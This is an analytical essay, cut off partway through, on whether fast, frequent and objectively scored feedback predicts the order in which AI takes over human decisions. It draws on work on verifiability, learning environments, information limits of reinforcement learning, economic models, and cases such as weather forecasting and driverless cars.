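# Feedback loop length as a predictor of where autonomous AI displaces human judgment

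## Feedback loops, scores and the handover of judgment

Feedback loop length is the time between a decision and a result that shows how good the decision was. A program playing chess against itself gets that result in a few seconds. A company bidding on an advertising slot gets it in anything from a second to a few weeks, depending on whether the company counts clicks or sales. A ministry that rewrites the school curriculum may wait ten or fifteen years, and even then may have no way to tell whether the rewrite did any good.

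Some AI researchers think autonomous AI will first take over decisions from people in work whose results come back quickly, often and with an objective score, and last in work whose results come late or have no agreed score. An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step approval. In *Verifiability* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar claim about verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably someone can check a finished piece of work. He calls it the "most predictive feature" of what AI will automate. Jason Wei calls a similar idea a law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Both have in mind reinforcement learning, training in which a system tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that scored well.

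The claim is about the order in which AI displaces human judgment, and it gives no dates. It would still hold if AI took over everything within five years, as long as AI took over ad bidding before policy.

### Five properties of feedback

People who say "fast feedback" often mean several things at once, including short delay and high frequency. Delay is the length of the loop, and frequency is how many decisions of the same kind produce a result in a given period. The two often go together, but not always. A life insurer sells thousands of policies a week but waits decades to learn how they turned out. A presidential campaign gets its result on election night, but only once every four years.

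The objectivity of the score also matters. A scored outcome is a result that a fixed rule turns into a number or a pass/fail, without anyone's opinion. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives an example from economics. You can insure yourself against rain tomorrow, because a court can establish whether it rained, but you can't insure yourself against feeling discouraged.

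Noise is the part of a result that comes from luck. In poker, the score for a hand is exact and arrives within minutes, but good players still lose many hands, so a single hand is weak evidence of how well anyone played it.

The last property is traceability, or whether anyone can connect the result to the decision. Someone who sees an advertisement and then buys the shoes might have bought them anyway. Advertisers therefore compare people who could see the ad with a control group who could not, and *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (2018) works out how large the audience must be for the comparison to be informative. In reinforcement learning, this difficulty is called the credit assignment problem. When a game ends in a win after two hundred moves, the system has to work out which of them mattered. Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal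 Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a serious obstacle outside games, since most decision problems give feedback that is "noisy, delayed, and with little or no information about the causes".

The five call for different remedies. More cases will average out noise but won't improve traceability, which usually takes a control group. No amount of data will settle what a good school is if parents and ministers disagree about it. Delay is the hardest to fix. People get round it either with a proxy, a quantity they measure in place of the goal because it is available sooner or more cheaply, or with a simulator, a program that plays out the results of actions so that people can practise without waiting for real outcomes.

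Loop length is also different from task length, as two of Wei's examples show. A team of engineers might need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Proposing a new diet takes one sentence ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), but finding out whether it is good for people in general takes years.

Loop length is also different from how quickly someone must act. Some decisions go to machines because people are too slow to make them. Nobody can approve a bid that has to go out within a fraction of a second. High-speed trading and ad bidding combine fast feedback with a need for fast action, so when a machine takes them over, either could be the reason. Cases where only one of the two is present are better evidence. In programming, for example, tests give results in seconds, but the programmer doesn't have to hurry.

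### Stages of handover

People tend to give up a class of decisions gradually. At the advice stage, the system makes suggestions and a person decides. At the approval stage, the system works out what to do and a person signs off each decision. At the supervision stage, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. At the last stage, people have no routine role. Somebody may look at the monthly figures, but nobody follows the decisions as the system makes them. Handover is the point between approval and supervision at which the system starts making a class of decisions without a person approving each one.

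Engineers have used scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. For current AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These levels don't exactly match the stages above. The approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential, so most of the decisions have already passed the point of handover. Scales also differ on the highest level. Feng and colleagues give the observer an emergency off-switch, whereas one of the scales in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines full autonomy as the system performing all tasks "without oversight or control". This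 difference is large enough to justify treating supervision as a separate stage.

Human approval can be a weaker check than it appears. Feng and colleagues worry that users will stop paying attention and rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. Weapons research offers some experimental support. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, describes an experiment by Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators whose job was to approve them became significantly less accurate. ICRAC objects even more strongly to giving the operator only a brief chance to veto, which leaves no time for doubt. Someone who approves five hundred items an hour has arguably already handed over the judgment, even if they still formally make the decision.

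Where a system sits on the scale is partly a choice. Feng and colleagues argue that a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while a fairly weak one can run unattended if the task is simple enough. For the claim about feedback loops to hold, good feedback has to make AI competent at a task, and that competence has to lead people to hand the task over. Evidence for one of these steps is not necessarily evidence for the other.

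Displacing a person's judgment is different from displacing their job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and note that a designer can automate each to a different degree. They also note that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A bank can let software decide every loan application and still employ its loan officers to find customers and handle complaints. Conversely, a firm can cut half of its analysts and have the remaining ones make all the decisions. Employment figures are therefore a poor guide to how much judgment people have handed over to software.

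### Why human judgment also depends on feedback

Psychologists who study expertise have found that people need feedback, just as machines do. In 2001, Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments. Feedback in a kind environment is accurate and plentiful and links each outcome to the judgment behind it, while feedback in a wicked one is poor, misleading or missing.

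*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story Hogarth first used to explain the idea, about a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. He felt patients' tongues, and his gloomy forecasts invariably came true because his hands were spreading the disease. His feedback was fairly quick and plentiful, and it was clear whether a patient had developed typhoid, but it lacked traceability. A learning environment can therefore be wicked even when feedback is fast, and a field can do well on four of the five properties and still teach people something false.

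Hogarth and colleagues make the distinction more exact by comparing the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which that person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match and wicked if they differ systematically. In their main example, a personnel manager hires only people who score high on a test, and so never finds out how the low scorers would have done. If the new recruits also do well partly because they get excellent mentors, the test will look better than it is. An environment in which the test predicts performance only loosely is still kind if there is no systematic mismatch, though predictions in a very noisy kind environment can be worse than in some wicked ones. More cases help the manager with noise, but may not help at all with a systematic mismatch. A learning system that had only this manager's files would face the same problem.

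*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the best-known statement of when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these two conditions despite expecting to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong and Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition works. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick individual stocks do not meet both conditions, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect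 it. In Philip Tetlock's study of long-range political forecasts, highly educated experts also did poorly, forecasting no better than untrained newspaper readers.

The regularity requirement matters for AI too, since it limits what feedback can teach. Even instant, perfectly scored feedback on flips of a fair coin will not teach anyone to predict the next flip.

Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on some short-term tasks, but feedback on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The confidence they gain from the short-term tasks carries over to the long-term judgments, and it is no guide to whether they are right. The claim about AI therefore applies more naturally to a class of decisions than to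 a profession, since one profession may include both decisions with ample feedback and decisions without it.

In slow-feedback domains, results take months or years, or nobody can trace them to a single decision. If AI displaces human judgment later in these domains, people will hold on longest to the decisions they have had the least opportunity to become good at. Keeping those decisions would be little evidence of skill, since simple statistical rules often do better than experts where cues are weak. It would largely reflect how hard it is for anyone, human or machine, to show an improvement.

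### How many decisions it takes to learn something

Just how hard is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose someone wants to know whether a new way of deciding beats the old one, and assigns cases to the two at random. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of cases needed in each group, or "arm": sixteen times the variance of the results, divided by the square of the difference to detect. For pass/fail results with a success rate of p, the variance is p(1−p), and the rule becomes

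n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²

where δ is the difference between the two success rates. The 16 is less arbitrary than it looks. As *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) sets out, it comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a difference that is really there.

Suppose an ad bidder tests whether a new bidding rule raises the share of clicks that turn into sales from 2.0% to 2.1%. Then p is 0.02, δ is 0.001, and n is 16 × 0.0196 / 0.000001, or about 314,000 clicks per arm. (Using the average of the two rates for p gives about 321,000.) The two arms together need about 627,000 clicks, which a bidder with a million clicks a day collects in about fifteen hours.

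A government body that makes one major decision a year and gets half of them right might hope that a new procedure will raise this to 60%. That improvement is a hundred times larger in percentage points. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the rule gives 400 decisions per arm. Heller's *Sample Size & Power* gives 388, using a more precise method. At one decision a year, two arms of 400 would take 800 years. Because n grows with the inverse square of δ, detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take 3,200 years.

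The formula does not include delay. If sales took a week to register, the bidder would wait eight days instead of one, and if each government decision took five years to show results, the total would rise from 800 years to 805. The government's experiment is impractical because its decisions are too infrequent. Delay instead limits how often anyone can revise a method in light of results, to about fifty times a year with a week's delay and twice a decade with a five-year delay. "Feedback loop length" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what the claim is about, since frequency can matter more than length.

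Eight hundred towns that face the same decision could run the experiment in a single year, if the towns were similar enough and somebody could assign the procedures at random. Besides counting successes, officials and AI systems also reason from theory, history and cases elsewhere, and the formula doesn't measure how much they can learn that way.

The table below gives rough placements for six fields. A wide range means that one field contains decisions with very different feedback.

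| Field | Delay | Frequency | Objectivity of the score | Noise | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Under a second to years | Thousands a day to a few a year | High (profit or loss) | High | Good for a single trade, poor for the reasoning behind it |
| Games | Seconds to hours | As many as the computer can play | High (the rules decide) | None in chess, high in poker | Clear for the game, harder for a single move |
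| Ad bidding | Seconds for clicks, days or weeks for sales | Up to millions a day | High for clicks and sales | High for any one bid | Weak without a control group |
| Code | Seconds for tests, months for upkeep | Many a day | High where tests exist, low for design | Low for tests | Good for a failed test, poor for slow decay |
| Research | Minutes for a computer-checked proof, years for a diet | Many a day to a few in a career | High for proofs, low for the choice of question | Low for proofs, high for trials on people | Good in controlled experiments, poor for research agendas |
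| Policy | Years | A few a decade | Low (people dispute the goal) | High | Poor |

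## The view that fast, scored feedback decides the order

The case for this view starts from how AI systems learn. Wei's verifier's law makes two claims. Training AI to do a task gets easier in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei gives no units, so "proportional" is loose, but he does break verifiability down into five conditions:

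1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check ranks solutions from better to worse instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's conditions cover objectivity, delay, frequency and noise in some form. They leave out traceability, probably because Wei has in mind tasks that, unlike a tax reform, end in a finished solution someone can check by itself. Wei also adds a condition about ranking. If a system fails every attempt at a hard problem, a pass/fail check gives it nothing to learn from, but a check that ranks the failures shows which came closest.

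Wei argues that neural networks learn most when they can make many adjustments with plenty of information behind each one. His evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks (standard tests), and that virtually all the popular ones meet every condition except the one about ranking. This evidence is limited because there are few slow or subjective benchmarks to compare against. Wei himself says that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would struggle to become popular.

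AlphaEvolve is a better example. This Google system proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best ones. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. A program can check any arrangement in a moment, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better, so the problem meets all five conditions. Most machine learning systems must also do well on cases they haven't seen, but here the system only needs to find one good arrangement, even if its method works for nothing else. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

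People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, running them takes seconds. The order in which AI takes over tasks would then depend partly on where people bother to build checks.

Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with earlier computers. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would change a job was whether someone could write the work down as rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Developers now state an objective and let training search for a program that meets it, so the better predictor is whether AI can practise the task. He thinks practice requires an environment that is resettable (the system can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Policy fails most obviously on resetting,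 since no government can go back to 2008 and try a different bank bailout. Where AI can't practise, it has to imitate people or rely on skills carrying over from other tasks, and Karpathy expects progress there to lag.

One of his examples of a verifiable quantity is the time people spend watching videos. The score is exact and arrives quickly, but it is a questionable measure of whether the videos benefit anyone. Verifiability in his sense predicts what AI will become good at, whether or not the score reflects something people want.

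In *What's Easy Now?*, the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker applies the same idea to programming. He expects that in the long run, system software, such as the storage engine inside a database, will be easier for AI than websites, although most people think the opposite. A storage engine has a fairly simple specification, and tools can test code against it without human help. Only people can tell whether a website is pleasant to use, and they are slow and inconsistent judges. If Brooker is right, that would be better evidence for the idea than another solved benchmark, because judging by apparent difficulty would lead to the wrong prediction.

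### From good feedback to handover

Even if Wei and Karpathy are right about training, someone still has to decide to hand the work over to AI, and feedback could affect that decision in several ways.

Fast feedback lets buyers test a system before they trust it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first AI products to catch on were for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds. A company considering an ad-bidding agent can give it 1% of the budget for a week and look at the sales. A bank considering a system for ten-year loans can try it on old loans, but the bank, like Hogarth's personnel manager, doesn't know how the applicants it turned down would have done.

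Fast feedback also makes errors easier to correct, and often the system can correct them itself. Brooker describes a coding agent as a feedback loop around a flawed component. The language model writes something, the test fails, and the agent tries again. Retrying helps even if the model has learned nothing new in training. With slow feedback, errors accumulate. An insurer that sells 2,000 policies a week at the wrong price will have sold about a million of them by the time a ten-year result comes in.

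Competition also spreads delegation faster where results appear quickly. If one advertiser hands its bidding to an agent and gets cheaper sales, the savings show up in its accounts within weeks, and rivals have to copy it or lose business. Even if a ministry delegated its curriculum decisions well, the results would take a decade to appear, and other ministries would have no reason to follow.

Feedback's effects on competence and trust can diverge. If training on scored tasks also improves performance on unscored ones (carry-over), AI could become good at slow work without any slow feedback. Buyers would still be unable to test it, so distrust might preserve the order in which AI displaces human judgment even after competence no longer followed that order. Competition could also push firms to delegate work they can't test.

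### How much a result can teach

The argument about training has a mathematical core. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded gives on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits of information. This is never more than one bit, and it reaches one bit only when p is 0.5. At a success rate of 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out, a system therefore learns most when it passes about half the time, which helps to explain why self-play (practice against an opponent about as good as itself) has worked so well.

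If k trials run in parallel and each takes time T, they give at most k/T bits per unit of time. Ten years contain about 316 million seconds, so with the same number of parallel trials, a ten-second check can give information about 30 million times as fast as a ten-year outcome.

More parallel trials would close the gap, but they are hard to run in slow domains. If some 200 countries each ran a separate ten-year policy experiment, they would yield at most 20 bits a year. A single computer running one ten-second check after another could yield about three million. Since k/T is the number of results per unit of time, delay lowers it only where the number of trials in progress is limited, as it tends to be when each trial takes up a real company, patient or country.

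Noise further reduces the information in each result. If luck reverses the outcome 40% of the time, a single result provides at most 1 − H(0.4), or about 0.03 bits, of information on whether the decision was good, so getting one bit would take more than thirty such results.

The argument's weak point is that it counts only the final result. Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another company. Very little of what she knows comes from the one bit of information about whether her last one succeeded. She also watched how customers, employees and investors behaved, and worked out why. Patel thinks it is unclear what the AI equivalent would be. The k/T limit applies to learning from scores, so a system that learned from experience more as she does could avoid much of it.

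The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related argument in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), but he counts computation instead of time. Language models first learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Each token can teach them up to 16 bits at the start and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it finds out whether its answer was right, which gives it less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a model uses about a million tokens per attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour and a half. For month-long projects, he quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

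Ord stresses that these are upper limits and that some information, such as whether an attempt succeeded, is nearly always more worth having than the exact wording of an old forum comment. He still thinks the gap is large enough to matter, and expects it to make AI strong in the areas companies train it on and uneven elsewhere.

Partial credit would do little to close a gap of 30 million. A score that can take many values carries more than one bit, but even a 32-bit number could carry at most 32, and Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Dwarkesh Patel describes two other methods: estimating the final score partway through an attempt, and rewarding good early steps in an attempt that ends badly. He adds that AI developers have so far struggled to build useful measures of this sort for language models. For a ten-year outcome, someone would also have to know which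 early signs predict success, and people in slow-feedback domains often don't know this.

Progress on long tasks has nevertheless been fast. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that AI "time horizons" grew about sixfold in nine months. A time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR warns that this is not how long AI can work independently. It also differs from feedback loop length. The growth suggests that Ord's limit hasn't held AI back much where scoring is quick, but it is little guide to work that takes years to score.

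### An earlier forecast based on feedback

Forecasters had used a version of this idea before reinforcement learning became central to language models. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an economic impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Her formula includes an "effective horizon length", H:

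training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model uses per second of experience, P is the number of adjustable values in the model, and K·P^α is the number of horizons' worth of data that a model of that size needs. H is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. H grows, under the definition in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, when scores are sparse or noisy, when consequences take a long time to play out, and when rare cases matter a lot. It therefore combines several properties of feedback in one number.

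Training computation rises in direct proportion to H. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on the value of H. She expected short-horizon models to handle customer service, routine coding, and the work of personal and research assistants, which is roughly the order that Wei and Karpathy would predict. For long horizons, AI Futures Project offers the intuition that nobody can make an AI in a data centre practise founding a company or fighting a war a billion times a day.

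Cotra's forecast put such AI around the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress and finds that the choice of horizon had little to do with it. She had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. As a result, the effective computation available for training grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

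This affects the dates more than the order, but it also shortens the time between domains. The estimates for short and long horizons differ by a factor of about ten million. At growth of 3.6 times a year, the long-horizon work would become feasible almost thirteen years after the short-horizon work. At 10.7 times a year, the gap would be just under seven years. Even if feedback completely decided the order, only a few years might separate the first domains from the last.

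### What two economic models imply

Catalini and colleagues built feedback delay into a model of when people can afford to check an AI's work. The cost of checking a task is

c_H = w · t_fb / S

where w is the wage of the expert who checks it, t_fb is the feedback latency (their term for loop length), and S is the expert's stock of experience. It may seem odd to multiply the wage by the whole delay, since nobody pays an expert to sit and wait for ten years. The reasoning is that whoever signs off on the work remains liable for any error until it comes to light. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned expert can often foresee how something will turn out. Such experts also charge more, though, and if their wages rise faster than their experience, checking gets more expensive.

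A second formula gives the cost of automating the task, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow. AI is cheaper when this cost is below w, and people can afford to check the work when c_H is below a budget B. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones.

| | People can afford to check the work | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than people** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
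| **AI is more expensive than people** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The condition for affordable checking rearranges to t_fb < B·S/w, which limits how long a feedback loop can be before checking becomes unaffordable. Doubling the budget doubles this limit, but automation may lower it over time. If AI does the routine work through which junior staff used to become experts, S falls, and tasks that people could once afford to check become too expensive.

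Delay appears only in the formula for checking, not in the one for automating, so the model does not support the idea that slow feedback stops AI from becoming competent. As computing power grows, AI becomes the cheaper option for every task, including the slow ones that began in the Pure Tacit Zone. The slow tasks then enter the Runaway Risk Zone, where Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy AI anyway, because the firm gets the savings at once, while the errors surface years later and much of the damage falls on other people. They cite Zillow Offers, which used an algorithm to price the houses it bought. The algorithm systematically overvalued them, and losses built up unnoticed until the business collapsed in 2021.

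The model therefore predicts that people will also hand decisions to AI where feedback is slow, but without verification. It supports the view that safe handover comes first where feedback is fast, but it does not imply that people will keep making slow-feedback decisions themselves for long. These results follow from the model's assumptions, although a case like Zillow illustrates them without testing them.

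Three economists at MIT, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, do connect feedback to what AI can do. In the simplest version of their model, the productivity of AI at task i is

ψᵢ = fᵢ · Dᵢ^η

where Dᵢ is the data that people and machines have generated by doing that task, and η, a number between 0 and 1, makes each extra piece of data less useful than the last. One can read fᵢ as the speed at which the task produces useful data. It is high for tasks that are easy to verify and low for long tasks with sparse rewards. The effect can be large. If η is 0.5, a task whose f is a hundred times lower needs ten thousand times as much data to reach the same productivity.

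Whether AI takes over the slow tasks depends on how easily other tasks can substitute for them. If other tasks are poor substitutes, people have to keep doing the slow ones, which keeps producing data, and AI eventually takes over all of them. If other tasks are good substitutes, production can shift towards work that already has plenty of data, and some tasks may stay with people indefinitely. Even where AI eventually takes over everything, the human share shrinks slowly, because people remain the cheaper option for some tasks for a long time.

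In their model, Farboodi and colleagues also let data from one task improve AI's performance on others. If a chain of such spillovers links every pair of tasks, every task is eventually automated, though those with weak links to the rest may take a long time. The strength of these spillovers in real AI systems is an open question. The researchers also interpret verifiable tasks as having a high f and use the model to work out what would follow, but they don't test that interpretation.

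### Ranking occupations

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, have come closest to turning the view into a detailed prediction. They took all 17,951 tasks in O*NET, a database of what workers in American occupations do, and had a language model judge how feasible it would be to train AI on each one by reinforcement learning. Tasks that require a body score zero, which rules out 43.9% of them. The rest get a mark from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions:

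- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how little the task varies from one case to the next
- how few decisions depend on earlier ones
- how often feedback arrives and how specific it is
- how easily a program can use the necessary tools
- whether the work ends in something concrete that someone can grade

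A task's score on the RL Feasibility Index is the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on more important tasks.

Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, just ahead of proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeeping cleaners, score zero because the work is physical, which has nothing to do with feedback. The difference by seniority is more relevant, with mid-level staff averaging 43 and executives, whose results tend to be slower and harder to score, averaging 34.

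An older index by Eloundou and colleagues rates tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take. Chief executives and musicians score high on that index and low on the new one. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on the older index and high on the new one, since their work involves little text but instruments quickly show whether things are going well. Across all tasks the two indices have a correlation of 0.91, but much of this comes from both giving physical work low scores. On digital tasks alone, the correlation is 0.379 with the most widely cited version of the older index and ranges from 0.549 to −0.102 with three other versions.

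For digital work, the two indices make noticeably different predictions, and data on where companies hand tasks to AI could show which predicts better. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink haven't made that comparison, but they name it as a next step. Until someone does, their index states the view carefully but offers little evidence for it. The instructions to the scoring model even include the premise that advances in reinforcement learning will help most with high-scoring tasks.

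Even if the prediction succeeded, it would be hard to tell whether fast feedback, objective scoring or something else was responsible, because the eight dimensions move together so closely that a single factor accounts for 69% of the variation. Some individual results also look strange. Mental health counsellors, for example, come out slightly above the median, even though the scoring guide uses psychotherapy outcomes as its example of contested professional judgment. Physical jobs probably pull the median down. Three language models ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.965. This suggests the scoring is consistent, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that all three share.

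### Weather and climate

Weather forecasting and climate projection share much of their physics but have very different feedback loop lengths. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its AI system four times a day and forecasts up to 15 days ahead, so each forecast can be checked against the actual weather within about two weeks. Developers could train the system without waiting for new results because they had an archive of past conditions.

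ECMWF (2025) put the system into regular operation on 25 February 2025, after more than a year of public trial forecasts. By many measures it outperformed the leading physics-based models, by up to 20%, and it used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF also tests outside models from DeepMind, Huawei, Microsoft and NVIDIA, running them every day and publishing their scores. It compares AI and physics-based forecasts on a graded measure, which gives more credit the closer the predicted probabilities come to what happened. Weather forecasting meets all of Wei's conditions except speed, and training on the archive makes up for the slow feedback.

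A projection of the climate in 2060 cannot be checked against the outcome until 2060. There is only one Earth to compare it with, and the outcome depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit in the meantime. A model that fits the past century well can still be wrong about a warmer climate for which no archive has data. AI can learn to imitate a physics-based climate model and run much faster, but its score then measures how closely it matches that model, which may be wrong.

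Weather is harder to forecast further ahead because small errors in the starting conditions grow. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports some improvement at two weeks ahead, less in weeks three and four, and only modest skill for whole seasons. Some of that decline would remain no matter how quickly forecasts were scored.

The weather case is good evidence that fast scoring helps AI become competent and helps institutions trust it. It is weaker evidence that fast scoring leads AI to displace human judgment, because another computer program already did most of the work that AI took on. ECMWF upgraded both the AI system and the earlier program in 2026 and continues to run them together, and people still decide whether to evacuate a town.

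## The view that stakes, law and organisations decide the order

Most governments would probably want an official to decide whether to evacuate a town even if AI could forecast floods perfectly. A wrong decision could kill people, and voters and courts expect somebody to answer for it. Some researchers think considerations like these explain the order of handover better than feedback does.

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe four steps by which AI reaches daily life: inventing methods, turning them into products, deciding to use a product, and spreading its use through society. Better AI research directly speeds up only the first step, and they expect the others to take decades, as they did with electricity. Factory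 owners who bought electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The benefits did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes are serious. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly flagging cases that a doctor had already noticed. Sepsis develops within days, so there were plenty of cases to test the tool on, but the test results were misleading.

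Stakes also change how good a system has to be. METR's time horizons are for a success rate of 50%, and Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, looks at what happens when half isn't enough. For the best models of early 2025, requiring 80% success cut the horizon from about an hour to 15 minutes. The odds of success had to rise fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the horizon fell fourfold. If that pattern holds, the horizon at a success rate of q is

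h(q) ≈ h(0.5) × (1 − q)/q

which makes it about a hundred times shorter at 99% than at 50%. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, that takes almost four years, and at the more recent pace of sixfold in nine months it takes just under two. Ho calls this a naive extrapolation, since there is little data at such high success rates. Still, it suggests that AI could take over two tasks with equally good feedback years apart because mistakes cost more in one of them. None of the eight dimensions of the RL Feasibility Index measures the cost of a mistake.

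Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs rather than by approving every decision. They think requiring approval each time would waste most of the benefit of automation, so either reviewers would start approving decisions without checking them or less careful competitors would win. Their view is compatible with handing decisions over to AI, and they disagree with Wei and Karpathy mainly about what has to happen before that handover.

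### Fast feedback without early handover

A driver gets constant feedback, since a car that drifts out of its lane does so within a second or two, and most trips end within the hour. Yet self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think the two learned in a similar way. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. But safety limited how far a car company could expand its testing in each round, while AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone.

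Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now has a good safety record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared it with human drivers over roughly 50 million miles and found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own analysis of 271 million miles, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), finds 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars is much harder to interpret than data on human drivers.

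Despite that record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The department called the incursions an imminent hazard to public safety and will keep the ban until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

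The order covers only California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo chose to stop freeway rides elsewhere too, though it had offered them in only five of its operating areas. Its cars still drive on city streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and there was no collision. The regulator therefore took a class of decisions back from a system that crashes far less than people do, because of the possible danger to road workers. It may well have been right, since a low average crash rate can hide a dangerous weakness in one kind of situation.

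In medicine, a machine called Sedasys, from a Johnson & Johnson company, sedated patients with propofol during routine examinations of the gut and monitored their vital signs. Feedback in medicine is rarely faster than this, since breathing and blood oxygen respond within minutes and most patients wake up soon afterwards. A doctor or nurse had to be present, but not an anaesthetist. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) puts the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 with the machine and $2,000 without it.

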